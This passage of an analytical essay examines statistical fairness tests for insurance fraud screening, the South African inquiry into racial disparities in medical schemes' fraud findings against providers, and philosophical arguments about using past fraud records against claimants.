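Equal hit rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose the insurer lowers its threshold to 10% for group B only, and group B's investigated claims are split evenly between 10% and 70% risk. The hit rate is then 40% in both groups, but the insurer investigates claims from group B at half the risk it requires for group A.

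A better test compares claims just above the threshold, where about 20% of each group's claims should be fraudulent. The test needs many such claims and a risk score that is equally reliable for both groups, which an insurer can't assume.

Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. If its own fraud findings counted as hits, MiDAS would have had a hit rate of 100% among people who did not reply, because it treated their silence as fraud. Withdrawn claims also make hit rates uncertain. In the Australian investigations that ASIC studied, the true share of fraud could have been anywhere from 4% to 19%, depending on how many of the claimants who withdrew were dishonest. If one group withdraws claims more often, perhaps because its members cannot afford a long dispute, the comparison between groups will depend on how the analyst counts those withdrawals.

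### Calibration and errors among honest claimants

A score is calibrated if, among claims that it puts at a 20% risk, about 20% are in fact fraudulent. For a fraud record, calibration across groups means that

P(Y = 1 | R = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, G = B)

where Y = 1 for a fraudulent claim, R = 1 for a claimant with a record, and G is the group. In other words, a record signals the same risk in both groups.

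Calibration can fail when records are less accurate for one group than for the other. If 44% of group A's records and 85% of group B's are wrong, the two reversal rates from Michigan, then with the same reoffending rates as before, a record means a 17.7% risk in group A and 6.2% in group B. An insurer that gives all records the same weight would treat group B's as almost three times as informative as they are. Like the proxy test, however, calibration does not show whether insurers have caught a larger share of the offenders in one group.

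The third check looks at honest claimants and asks what share of them the insurer investigates in each group:

P(I = 1 | Y = 0, G)

where I = 1 for an investigated claim. This comes closest to the complaint of someone who has done nothing wrong. It can also give a different answer from the other checks. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Its designers aimed for predictions that were equally reliable across racial groups. A later study found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

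The conflict comes from arithmetic. Suppose groups A and B each file 10,000 claims, and 2% of group A's claims and 4% of group B's are fraudulent. In both groups, the insurer investigates half of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims investigated | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Honest claims investigated | 490 of 9,800 | 480 of 9,600 |
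| Investigation rate | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Hit rate | 17% | 29% |

Honest people fare equally well in both groups, but neither the investigation rates nor the hit rates match. If t is the share of fraudulent claims that the insurer investigates, f the share of honest ones, and p the fraud rate in each group, the gap in investigation rates is

(t − f) × (p_B − p_A)

or 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.9 percentage points here. As Bargh and colleagues show, the gap disappears only if the groups commit fraud equally often or if t equals f. In the second case, the insurer picks honest and fraudulent claims at the same rate and might as well draw lots. They recommend checking whether the groups' underlying rates differ before relying on equal selection rates as a measure of fairness.

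The check on honest claimants has a practical advantage where fraud is rare, because an insurer can treat all unchecked claims as honest with little loss of accuracy, even though it does not know which are fraudulent. In the table, this would give error rates of 4.9% in both groups instead of the true 5%. The approximation works only if investigators correctly clear the honest people they check.

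M Y and colleagues found that their fraud model for online payments rejected honest customers from some countries more often than others, even though it did not use the customer's country. They reduced the differences by giving each country its own score threshold. An insurer that did the same for ethnic groups would have to use ethnicity in its decisions, which relying on fraud records is supposed to avoid.

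They also suggest at least 100 transactions in each subgroup as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates. That would be too few for insurance claims. If an insurer investigates 5% of honest claimants, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the insurer could not distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8%.

### Random audits

All these checks are easier if the insurer knows how common fraud really is in each group, and the most direct way to find out is to investigate a random sample of claims. This catches little fraud, but the share of sampled claims found to be fraudulent differs from the true fraud rate only because of chance and investigators' mistakes. Elzayn and colleagues used random tax audits for the same purpose.

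To test whether a fraud record predicts fraud, an insurer would draw random samples of claims from people with and without a record in each group. Investigators should follow the same procedure for every claim and decide whether it was fraudulent without knowing the claimant's record or group. Otherwise, knowing about the record could influence their decision.

The cost of the audits depends on what the insurer wants to estimate. Suppose the true fraud rates are 10% for people with a record and 2% for people without one. To estimate the eight-point difference to within four points, the insurer needs to audit about 260 claims from each group. At the earlier figures of £500 per check and £5,000 saved per fraud, the audits of people with a record break even. The audits of people without one cost a net £400 each, or about £104,000 in total. The insurer would also investigate about 490 honest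 people, roughly half of whom would have no record.

Comparing groups requires a much larger sample. If people with a record have a 10% risk in one group and a 12% risk in another, estimating that difference to within two percentage points requires about 1,900 people with a record in each group. Group A in the worked example has only 200.

The insurer can save some effort by giving suspicious claims a higher chance of selection, as long as every claim has some chance and the insurer records that chance. An analyst then counts a fraud found in a claim that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection as 100 frauds, and one found in a claim that had a 1-in-2 chance as two. But a few frauds found in claims that were unlikely to be selected can change the estimate a great deal.

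Checking randomly selected claims before paying them burdens honest customers, who may wait months for a car, and the insurer's accounts do not record this burden. The insurer could reduce it by paying these claims at once and checking them afterwards. It would lose some money on frauds it discovered too late to recover the payment, and it would still have to ask customers for documents and interviews after they thought their claims were settled.

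## The South African inquiry into fraud screening by medical schemes

In early 2019, Black doctors and other health workers in South Africa complained that medical schemes, the country's health insurers, were singling them out in fraud investigations. The investigations concerned providers, who bill the schemes for treating patients, rather than policyholders. The Council for Medical Schemes, which regulates the industry, appointed a panel of three advocates to investigate. The panel found a racial gap in the schemes' fraud findings, and the schemes replied that other differences between providers explained it.

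The dispute concerns section 59(3) of the Medical Schemes Act. Schemes commonly pay providers directly, and if a scheme later decides that a payment was not due, or that it lost money through theft, fraud, negligence or misconduct, the section allows it to deduct the amount from what it owes the provider for later work. According to the panel's final report, *Inquiry into Allegations of Unfair Racial Discrimination and Procedural Unfairness* (Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams, 2025), software flags a provider or somebody sends in a tip-off, staff ask the provider for more information, and the scheme decides whether the provider is guilty of "fraud, waste and abuse". The Act does not define this phrase, which can cover anything from organised fraud to an innocent mistake in a billing code.

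### What the panel measured

The panel obtained data from GEMS, the scheme for government employees, and from Discovery Health and Medscheme, which administer schemes on behalf of others. Each gave the panel a list of the providers it had found guilty between 2012 and June 2019. These were the schemes' own decisions, comparable to an insurer's refusal of a claim for fraud, and the panel did not judge whether any of them was right.

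The lists left out providers whom a scheme had investigated and cleared, so the panel could compare how often schemes found each group guilty, but not how often they investigated each group. Suppose a scheme investigates 10% of one group and 20% of another, and finds half of those investigated in each group guilty. The second group's rate of guilty findings is twice as high only because the scheme investigated that group at twice the rate. The rate would also be twice as high if the scheme investigated 10% of each group but found 40% of those investigated guilty in one and 80% in the other. The panel could not distinguish these two cases with its data.

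The lists did not record race either. Zaid Kimmie, the panel's statistician, inferred it from surnames. "Black" in his analysis includes people who identify as Indian or Coloured (a South African category for people of mixed ancestry). He then calculated

risk ratio = share of Black providers found guilty / share of other providers found guilty

A ratio of 1 means that the scheme found both groups guilty equally often. For the three organisations together, the ratio was almost 1.5, too high to be plausibly due to chance.

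The ratios varied by organisation and year. GEMS's rose from 1.5 in 2013 to 2.5 in 2017. Discovery's rose from 1.25 in 2014 to 1.61 in 2017 and then fell. Medscheme's was about 4 in 2016 and 2017, which the panel described as "400% more likely", although four times the rate is 300% more. Medscheme's ratios for earlier years are less reliable, because before 2016 it found only about 70 providers guilty each year.

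The gaps were wider in some professions:

| Risk ratio, 2012 to June 2019 | Medscheme | GEMS | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 12 | 6 | 1.87 |
| Dieticians | 9.52 | 3.86 | 4.85 |
| Social workers | 7.44 | 4.01 | 6.91 |
| Psychologists | 5.79 | 3.87 | 3.81 |
| Registered counsellors | 3.34 | 1.88 | 5.12 |
| Obstetricians | 2.45 | 4.11 | 1.37 |

The panel chose these professions because at least one ratio in each was above 4, so they are not typical. Some other professions showed no gap. The final report also gives figures for single professions in single years, such as a ratio of about 6.5 for anaesthetists at Medscheme in 2018. Twenty-six professions, three organisations and seven or eight years make roughly 600 such combinations, and a few would look extreme by chance. For diagnostic radiologists at Discovery in 2014, the ratio was 2.5, but the 95% confidence interval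 ran from 0.51 to 9.05.

In their interim report, *Inquiry into Allegations of Unfair Racial Discrimination and Procedural Unfairness*, Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams (2021) concluded from Kimmie's first results that all three organisations had unfairly discriminated against Black providers. The High Court had refused GEMS's request to block publication.

### The second analysis

Two of the schemes' criticisms led Kimmie to redo the work. One was that he had ignored how much business each provider did with a scheme. GEMS's actuaries gave the example of five Black practitioners with 95 consultations each and five others with five each. The Black practitioners would account for 95% of the consultations, so one would expect them to feature in more investigations even if the scheme treated every consultation alike. The other was that Kimmie's method had put hospitals and partnerships in the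 non-Black group by default, although they have no race.

He removed about 6,500 practices whose names marked them as corporate, fitted three logistic regressions to the remaining data, and converted their output into risk ratios. The first model used only race. The second added each provider's number of visits, and the third sorted providers into ten bands by that number so that a few very busy practices could not distort the result.

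| Risk ratio, all years, without corporate practices | Race only | With number of visits | With visits in ten bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | 1.99 | 2.39 | 1.57 |
| Medscheme | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.38 |
| Discovery | 1.48 | 1.80 | 2.34 |

Medscheme's ratio barely changed. It was 3.21 with corporate practices included, which Kimmie considered very close to his original result. GEMS's ratio fell when he used the bands, and in 2012 it was only 1.19, with an interval whose lower bound was 1. Volume of business therefore explained part of the gap at GEMS, though not most of it.

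Discovery's ratio rose after the adjustment, so a heavier workload among Black providers could not have explained the gap there. But the figure of 2.34 is odd because it is higher than every annual figure, and those ranged from 1.48 to 2.12. The annual figures are probably a better guide to the size of the gap.

GEMS accepted the adjustment for visits. Medscheme did not object to the method, but wanted to find out why its own calculations gave different results. Discovery argued that Kimmie should have weighted providers by their visits instead of adding visits to the model as a factor.

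### Race by surname

GEMS and Discovery also argued that surnames were an unreliable guide to race. GEMS said that its expert had found classification errors and nearly 8,000 state, group or corporate practices still in the data, but it never gave the panel the list. Discovery was in a weak position to object, because it had used names to infer race in its own data and had hired the accounting firm Deloitte to check the results. (Deloitte warned that nobody could measure the actual accuracy.)

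The panel's main answer was that Kimmie had counted people as non-Black unless he had reason to do otherwise, which should make the gap look smaller. Suppose a scheme finds 4% of 10,000 Black providers and 2% of 20,000 others guilty, a ratio of 2. If the analyst wrongly puts 3,000 of the Black providers in the other group, that group's rate rises to 2.26% and the ratio falls to 1.77. This reasoning holds only if the misclassified providers are as likely to have a guilty finding as other Black providers, an assumption Kimmie stated. He did not use addresses, so his method avoided the link between errors and neighbourhoods that distorted the inferred-race audit in North Carolina.

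Corporate practices had a similar effect. The schemes' complaint about these practices was justified, but removing them from the non-Black group did not help the schemes. When Kimmie did so, the overall ratio without other adjustments rose at all three organisations.

### Neutral software and tip-offs

All three organisations said their systems did not use race. Discovery had built its own risk-rating tool, GEMS's contractor used one from IBM, and Medscheme licensed one from Fair Isaac. Discovery's lawyers called the racial disparity "coincidental", saying it came from outside factors that happened to correlate with race.

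Ngcukaitobi and colleagues replied that indirect discrimination does not require intent, and that software did not make the final decisions. Staff investigated the flagged providers and decided who was guilty, so even a neutral flagging tool would not show whether staff were biased.

GEMS and Medscheme also argued that they had to investigate tip-offs and should not be held responsible for who was reported. Medscheme calculated that its ratio would fall to 2.99 without those cases, which left most of the gap. GEMS's actuaries put the ratio at 1.3 for cases from its hotline and 1.24 for cases from its software. The panel answered that a duty to investigate does not explain why Black providers were disproportionately likely to be found guilty afterwards.

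That answer is only partly convincing. If people report Black providers more often, and the scheme then judges every case by the same standard, it will still find a larger share of Black providers guilty. The panel could have tested this by comparing the outcomes of investigations, but it had not asked Kimmie to study who was flagged. However, a scheme chooses how much evidence it needs before it acts on a tip-off, so it is partly responsible for the results.

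Tip-offs matter even more if the industry is right that eight in ten investigations begin with one. That recent figure comes from the Health Funders Association, which represents schemes and administrators, as reported in Moonstone's *High Court upholds medical schemes’ recovery powers*.

### Direct payment as an explanation

Discovery's strongest argument was that direct payment, in which the scheme pays the provider instead of reimbursing the patient, gives providers more opportunity for fraud. Its own analysis accounted for direct payment, the year, and whether anyone had reported the provider in the previous year, which reduced the ratio to 1.09. Its outside experts split the providers into two groups and obtained ratios of 1.04 and 0.98. If those figures are right, Discovery came close to conditional parity, meaning equal rates among providers who are alike in the chosen respects.

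Kimmie argued that direct payment was not a confounder (a variable that creates a misleading association between two others). To be one, it would have to be associated with both race and guilty findings without being a consequence of race. In 2019, 81% of Black providers and 65% of others were on direct payment. Kimmie thought this was because Black providers more often treated patients who could not afford to pay first and claim the money back. That would make direct payment a "bad control", because holding it constant would remove part of the gap he was trying to measure. He also objected that Discovery's experts had dropped 2017, the year with the largest gap, as an outlier.

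The panel muddles this reasoning in its summary, stating that direct payment could not be a confounder because Black providers were more likely to be on it. But that association is one requirement for a confounder, and Kimmie objected to the causal order.

The percentages also suggest that direct payment could account for much of the gap at Discovery, but probably not all of it. Under the extreme assumption that every guilty finding concerned a provider on direct payment, and that race made no difference among those providers, the risk ratio would be 81/65, or about 1.25. Direct payment could then reduce Discovery's original ratio from 1.37 to about 1.10, close to the company's own figure, and the ratio without corporate practices from 1.48 to about 1.18.

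Kimmie's definition does not settle whether direct payment should count as an explanation. Even if being on direct payment is a consequence of race, it can be a legitimate reason for closer checks if providers on direct payment submit more false bills. Discovery would have needed evidence that they do, not just that it found more of them guilty. Medscheme's expert agreed with Kimmie that direct payment and tip-offs were not confounders, but argued that Medscheme did not control them and was not responsible for their effects.

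Medscheme had earlier proposed holding constant a longer list of variables, including the provider's profession, number of claim lines and membership of a scheme's network. Its ratio was 1.35, 1.02, 1.01 or 0.88, depending on which of them were held constant. The panel complained that the three organisations each named different factors and did not explain how they had chosen them.

### The missing test of earlier findings

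None of the defences in the final report relies on earlier findings of fraud against providers. Discovery's variable for a tip-off in the previous year comes closest, but it records a suspicion, which may have come from a patient, a competitor or a disgruntled employee. Medscheme's number of claim lines measures how much a provider billed, not whether the billing was suspicious.

| Variable | Who held it constant |
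|---|---|
| Year | Kimmie, Discovery, Medscheme |
| Profession | Kimmie, in separate tables; Medscheme |
| Number of visits or claim lines | Kimmie, Medscheme |
| Direct payment | Discovery |
| Tip-off | Discovery (previous year), Medscheme |
| Earlier finding of fraud, waste or abuse | Nobody |

The data identified providers by name and practice number over more than seven years, and Discovery complained that Kimmie's first analysis had counted some providers several times because they had been investigated in different years. An analyst could therefore have separated providers with a finding before 2016 from those without one, and compared the racial gap within each group from 2016 onwards.

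But the result would have been hard to interpret without an independent review of the old files, because the earlier findings came from the same systems that the complainants said were discriminatory.

### Did the groups behave alike?

Discovery objected that Kimmie had assumed a true risk ratio of 1 without justification. The panel accepted early in its report that a higher ratio could mean either that Black providers committed more fraud, waste and abuse or that the schemes were more inclined to find them guilty. It later ruled out the first possibility by stating that the two groups have "equivalent propensities", but cited no data. A random audit of providers' bills could have tested this claim.

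GEMS suggested that "societal ills" such as economic hardship might contribute to the racial gap, and one of Discovery's experts made a similar point. The panel considered it illogical to explain away racial disparities with social disadvantage, which is itself a result of the country's past. This reasoning is grounds for not using hardship to excuse the gap, but it doesn't show that hardship has no effect on billing.

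The panel also read too much into the statistics when it wrote that a very small P-value made it likely that race accounted for a gap. A small P-value is evidence that a gap is not due to chance, whatever its cause. Kimmie had warned that he had found a correlation and that another variable might be the cause.

However, part of the panel's argument did not require proof that Black providers and other providers behaved alike. The panel pointed out that even if every provider on the lists was guilty, a scheme could discriminate by catching guilty Black providers more often than other guilty providers. It also gave some weight to the complainants' experience, and asked only whether discrimination was more likely than not. On that basis, it accepted Kimmie's ratios as broadly correct.

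The inquiry's final conclusion was more limited than its interim one. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues found as a fact that the ratios showed racial discrimination, but made no legal finding of *unfair* discrimination under the Constitution or the Equality Act. They said that much had changed since 2019, that such a finding might lead to long litigation, and that individual cases were better decided on their own facts. They added that they were not calling the schemes racist.

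### Debts that providers signed for

Many complaints were about how schemes treated providers they suspected. Providers said that schemes bullied them, stopped paying them directly and pressed them to sign acknowledgments of debt for large sums. Schemes could demand money going back three years. If a scheme stopped direct payment, the provider had to collect fees from patients, many of whom could not easily pay, while negotiating with the scheme.

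The panel held that schemes exercise a public power when they recover money, and so must act reasonably and fairly. A scheme should notify the provider, allow a proper reply and decide impartially before making a deduction or ending direct payment. It should not punish a provider for refusing to hand over confidential patient files. The panel originally wanted audits to cover no more than 12 to 18 months, and an independent mediator to attend meetings. The schemes objected that some patterns, such as routinely charging for longer consultations than took place, show up only over a longer period. In the final report, the panel asked for a review of the three-year period and for some form of help for providers in negotiations.

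These findings bear on whether a scheme may use its old records to justify new investigations. A provider under financial pressure may sign an acknowledgment of debt to get paid again, so a signed acknowledgment is not necessarily an admission of fraud. A finding of "fraud, waste and abuse" may not involve dishonesty. Discovery said that less than 15% of its annual investigations concerned possible misreadings of billing codes, and has since set up a committee to separate honest errors from fraud. Before using an older entry as evidence of fraud, a scheme would have to check the file to find out what the provider did, whether they had a chance to reply, and why they signed.

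Records can also spread beyond the scheme that made them. The NHCPA, one of the associations that complained, said that GEMS had published a list of providers its members should not consult, and that most of the listed providers were Black.

The organisations told the panel in 2023 that they had changed their practices. GEMS had added a cooling-off period to its debt agreements and begun to take providers' income into account. Medscheme had replaced its software and now hid providers' details from staff until the new system flagged a provider. Solutionist Thinkers, another association of providers, agreed that GEMS had improved but said that Medscheme had gone "from better to worse".

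### Access to the algorithms

The interim report had recommended that schemes disclose how their algorithms work, including the inputs, to the people affected. Discovery answered that this would help dishonest providers avoid detection. As a compromise, the final report proposes that if schemes will not publish the details, the regulator should at least have full access to their software, algorithms and AI programs. Medscheme's new system, which uses machine learning on billing patterns, showed why this access was needed. Medscheme described the system as neutral but did not tell the panel what data went into it, although it offered to discuss this further.

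The panel also wanted the schemes and the regulator to calculate Kimmie's risk ratios every year for each profession. This would reveal a growing gap much sooner than a six-year inquiry, but would not show whether tip-offs, software or investigators' decisions caused it. To show that, the schemes would have to report how many providers of each race they flagged, investigated and cleared.

### After the final report

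The regulator published the report in July 2025, and parts of the industry strongly contested it. In March 2026, the regulator issued Circular 10 as an immediate measure while it worked on longer-term rules, according to Moonstone's *CMS moves to rein in how medical schemes investigate fraud*. Members of parliament's health committee thought the regulator's presentation to them that month offered "more in hopes and intentions" than in measurable action (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

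A company owned by the South African Society of Physiotherapy asked the High Court in Pretoria to strike down section 59(3), arguing that it made a scheme "judge, jury, and executioner" in its own dispute. The court dismissed the case on 17 June 2026. According to Moonstone, Judge Corrie van der Westhuizen read the section together with the rest of the Act, which lets providers appeal to the regulator, and held that any weaknesses in the procedures were a matter for new regulations. Later that month, the physiotherapists said they were considering their next steps.

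The ruling concerned schemes' power to recover money and did not decide whether they had discriminated by race. The Board of Healthcare Funders, an industry body, welcomed the ruling because it protects members' money, but acknowledged concerns about how schemes use this power and accepted that more consistency and transparency would help. The Health Funders Association said that schemes recover about R1 billion a year and that these recoveries, together with deterrence, keep contributions 4% to 8% lower.

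Deneys, a South African law firm, points out that the judgment does not seem to consider whether a scheme or its administrator is legally competent to find that someone committed theft or fraud. If a court held that it is not, a scheme could hardly treat its own past findings as established fraud when deciding whom to investigate next.

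## Moral tests for holding a person's past against a claim

Even if a fraud record is accurate, an insurer needs a reason for holding it against someone whose present claim may be honest. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, draw on legal scholarship to list six questions that affect whether people think it fair for insurers to use a trait:

- Control: could the customer have avoided it?
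- Mutability: does it change over time?
- Prediction: do people with the trait cost more?
- Causality: does the trait bring about losses?
- Past prejudice: does using it add to the disadvantage of a group that has already suffered discrimination?
- Valuable behaviour: does using it discourage people from doing something useful?

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Hinsch (2026) adds a proportionality test, under which even a sound prediction does not justify a burden that is excessive for what the decision maker gains. A trait can fail one of these tests and still be acceptable. Nobody controls their age, for example, but many people tolerate its use in pricing.

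### Responsibility

Past fraud does very well on the test of control, because someone who claims for a television they never owned has chosen to lie, whereas nobody chooses their race. Frees and Huang's example of an acceptable factor is a high-performance car, because the customer decides whether to buy one. Fraud looks like an even better factor because it is wrong as well as chosen.

Control is a matter of degree, though. Crooked Timber's *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* points out that injustice affects the conditions under which people choose, as when a poor neighbourhood has no shops selling healthy food. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) cites an argument that people have stronger incentives to deceive where lawful work is scarce. Hardship may make a padded claim less blameworthy, but fraud is still unlike race, because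 many people facing the same hardship stay honest.

The argument from choice is much weaker if the person may not have cheated, as when a claimant disputes a finding that no court has examined. If insurers record fraud whenever they think it more likely than not, they will make some entries when they are only 60% sure. Even if they judge their own confidence well, 40 in every 100 of those entries will be about people who did nothing wrong.

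Someone who chooses to settle has not necessarily chosen to cheat. The strength of a signature as evidence of guilt, as with the acknowledgments of debt in South Africa, depends on how many innocent people would also sign. Suppose a provider is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 80% of guilty providers sign. If only 10% of innocent providers sign, a signature raises the probability of guilt to 89%. If pressure makes 60% of innocent providers sign, the probability rises only to 57%.

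Fraud by someone else in the household fails the test of control. If a man fakes a burglary and claims on the family's home policy without his wife's knowledge, an insurer that later links her claims to the same address makes her answer for his decision. The legal philosopher Hellman (2020) discusses a similar case in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. Brett, a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, is up for parole. Data suggest that people from such families reoffend more often, but Hellman leaves open whether the state should count this against him. Unlike Brett, the wife has committed no crime. Her husband's record might help predict fraud if he still prepares the family's claims, but the insurer could not justify using it on the grounds that she is responsible for what he did.

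An insurer could argue that people may fairly bear a burden if they had a real chance to avoid it. This argument doesn't require blame, but it does require that the person committed the fraud. It is better than arguing only that a fraud record helps predict fraud, because ethnicity may also predict fraud, and the record was supposed to be different because it reflects a choice. Neither argument blames the claimant, so both avoid the question of whether the insurer's own past undermines its standing to blame. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, argue that injustice can undermine a state's standing to blame offenders, and a critic could say something similar about an insurer that had checked some groups unfairly often.

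### Prediction and cause

According to Frees and Huang, the better a factor predicts, the more readily people tolerate it. Fraud records have not yet been shown to predict well.

The test of causality is stricter. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) says that one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second. By this definition, a register entry does not cause later fraud, because deleting it would not make anyone more honest. The entry may be a sign of a cause, such as a willingness to lie, knowledge of how to fool an insurer, or debts that led to the first fraud. The difference matters because someone who has paid off their debts may no longer have any reason to cheat.

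Hinsch doesn't think a statistical model needs a causal explanation. A trait is relevant to such a model if it predicts the outcome, and procedural fairness then requires the predictions to be equally reliable in every group. If a fraud record failed this calibration check, it would be unfair to use it in the same way for every group, however plausible the causal explanation.

Many people want an explanation of why data predicts claims, particularly one about good and bad behaviour. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat reported a nationally representative survey in which Americans drew strong moral distinctions between types of data, even when told that the data predicted insurance claims. Her earlier research on credit scores in car insurance, summarised by Stanford University, found that policymakers objected when the scores seemed to hold people accountable for things that were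 not their fault. Fraud records fit these intuitions well because the idea that a cheat will cheat again is familiar. That familiarity is also a reason for caution, since it can make people less inclined to ask for data.

### The claimant as an individual

A claimant with a record of fraud can object that the insurer is judging her by what other people did. If past offenders have a 30% risk of cheating on their next claim, as in the earlier example, then 30 in 100 people with a similar past do so, but the insurer can't tell from this whether she is one of them. Hinsch imagines the same complaint from an ambitious woman whom employers pass over because women more often leave their careers for family reasons: "Don't judge me by my group!" The claimant's complaint is weaker because she joined her group by committing fraud, but the insurer still needs statistics about other people to use her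 old offence in assessing her new claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several views on judging people by generalisations about a group. Some philosophers want decision makers to use narrower groups, so an insurer would distinguish a 19-year-old who added £200 to a claim from someone who staged five accidents. Others accept generalisations if the decision maker also considers how the person has used their autonomy. An insurer would then give weight to, for example, ten years of honest claims since the offence.

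Hinsch also discusses an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. The security staff do not know this, and Hinsch thinks it would be indefensible to require them always to act on what the passenger knows about himself. A claimant may know that her pipe burst, but her insurer has to find out. This justifies asking her questions, and her answers should count for more than her record. If 90% of honest claimants and only 10% of dishonest ones could produce a plumber's report and photographs, producing them would cut the probability that she is dishonest from 30% to under 5%. An insurer that still refused to pay because of her record would be treating her purely as a statistic.

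To answer properly, the claimant has to know that the record prompted the questions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation because they need to know how others reach decisions about them, both to correct errors and to decide how to act.

### Hellman on compounding injustice

In Hellman's view, someone compounds an injustice if they treat it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to do something that worsens the victim's harm. Her main example is a life insurer that charges Amy more because she has suffered domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, but its price adds a financial cost to the abuse. Hellman thinks this gives the insurer a moral reason not to charge more. Other reasons can outweigh it, but she believes they don't in Amy's case. The insurer could spread the cost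 over all its customers, but competitors might then undercut it, so a law may be necessary.

An insurer that relies on a false fraud record produced by biased checks clearly compounds an injustice. This is harder to say about accurate records. In the earlier example of unequal scrutiny, insurers had caught 60% of past offenders in group B and only 20% in group A. Hellman's principle also covers comparative wrongs, in which someone fares worse than others without adequate justification. A guilty person in group B could therefore complain about the unequal scrutiny even though the record is true. But unlike Amy, that person also did something wrong.

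In another example, closer to this case, Hellman imagines being in a relationship with an abusive partner who was himself abused. The danger is reason enough to leave, but his history still counts, perhaps in favour of giving him time to get help. By the same reasoning, an insurer may check a past offender from an over-investigated group but has a reason to keep the check short. This reason applies even without proof that past scrutiny was biased, because Hellman considers good grounds for suspecting an injustice sufficient. The reason becomes stronger as the injustice becomes more likely.

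Eidelson replies that a trait's history does not matter in this way. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him prone to violence. Eidelson argues that the state is not using the abuse against him, because the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. An insurer could likewise say that it cares only whether someone lied, and that an accurate record of lying would be useful even if every group had faced equal scrutiny.

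He explains the unease about Amy in two other ways. An insurer may seem to accept a wrong by profiting from it, and the insurer adds to the burden on someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own. Neither explanation fits a proven fraudster very well.

Eidelson's main concern is future harm. Inequality that follows racial lines reinforces stereotypes and isolates communities, so institutions have a reason not to prolong it, whatever its origin. This would be a reason to worry about investigation rates of 5.9% and 7.7% even if every record were true and all past checks had been fair. But because the objection depends on results, it would fail if a new rule left the disadvantaged group worse off, for example because insurers stopped selling policies in some areas.

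Hellman has responded that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. According to Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the intuitions behind Hellman's principle come mostly from a different duty, which is not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. The two duties protect different claimants. A rich man with a false fraud record from a biased check has a strong complaint under Hellman's principle but a weak one under Lippert-Rasmussen's. The reverse is true for a woman whom discrimination has kept poor but whose fraud record has nothing to do with that discrimination.

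Eidelson's reply is persuasive for accurate records. It is hard to see why an insurer should ignore a real fraud just because others got away with theirs. But the reply does not show that a gap is fair whenever fraud records explain it, since Eidelson himself would object to some of those gaps.

### Whether one record can justify four burdens

An insurer can respond to a fraud record with a short extra check, a long investigation, a higher premium or a refusal of cover. A short check is the easiest to justify. If the insurer asks for two more receipts and pays within a week, an honest claimant loses little, so even a fairly weak record might justify the check. The burden grows if the same person is checked on every claim for five years.

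A long investigation may harm honest claimants more than it benefits the insurer. Suppose ten past offenders make claims and three of them are cheating. At the earlier figures of £500 per check and £5,000 saved per fraud, investigating all ten gains the insurer £10,000 after costs, or about £1,430 for each of the seven honest claimants. If each of them waits nine months for a car, the gain outweighs the burden only if a month without a car costs them less than about £160. At a 10% risk of fraud, the insurer only breaks even, so it has no gain to justify any delay.

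Individual burdens can differ greatly from these averages. A family with two cars may hardly notice the delay, while a night worker with no other transport could lose his job. Hinsch argues that the burden on the most disadvantaged people must also be reasonable, but leaves the exact limit to common sense and a fair political process. An insurer could lend a car to claimants who appear honest, or pay the undisputed part of a claim early.

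A higher premium affects everyone with a record, including people who never claim again. Suppose one customer in ten makes a claim each year, and past offenders cheat on 30% of claims instead of 2%. If the insurer never catches them, each past offender costs it an average of £140 a year more than other customers (0.1 × 0.28 × £5,000). If it investigates all their claims and catches every fraud, it avoids that loss and spends £50 a year per past offender on checks. An insurer that investigates every claim and also charges the full £140 is charging people for fraud it expects to prevent.

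Many countries let insurers share information to prevent fraud. Frees and Huang also say that using this information for other purposes, such as setting prices, could eventually make customers less willing to accept their duty to be truthful with insurers.

Refusing to issue a policy is the harshest form of discrimination on Frees and Huang's list. They observe that people judge fairness differently when insurance is compulsory or nearly so, because it is then more a social good than an ordinary product. A driver who cannot get insurance may be unable to drive legally, even though seven in ten past offenders in the example would be honest in their next claim.

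The shared registers make refusal more serious, because one company's finding can affect a person's chances with every other insurer. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a similar concern about lending, where someone wrongly rejected by one bank can try another unless every bank uses the same tool. A register entry that justifies a week of questions therefore may not justify a refusal. Before refusing, an insurer should have much stronger evidence, such as a court judgment for serious fraud, and a good reason to think that checking future claims would not protect it.

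### Expiry and second chances

Frees and Huang suggest that people may tolerate pricing by age because everyone is young and then old, so the advantages and disadvantages even out over a lifetime. A fraud record does not even out this way. If the record never expired, someone who padded a claim at 20 could do nothing to change how insurers treated them at 50, and the argument that they control the burden would be much weaker.

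How long a past fraud should count depends partly on how quickly the risk falls, which nobody seems to have measured for insurance fraud. Suppose a past offender starts with a 30% risk, compared with 2% for everyone else, and the difference halves every two years. After about three and a half years the risk drops below 10%, and a check is no longer worth its cost at the earlier figures. A British register entry would still have almost a year and a half left. If the difference halved only every five years, the risk would stay above 10% for about nine years, longer than even the Dutch maximum of eight.

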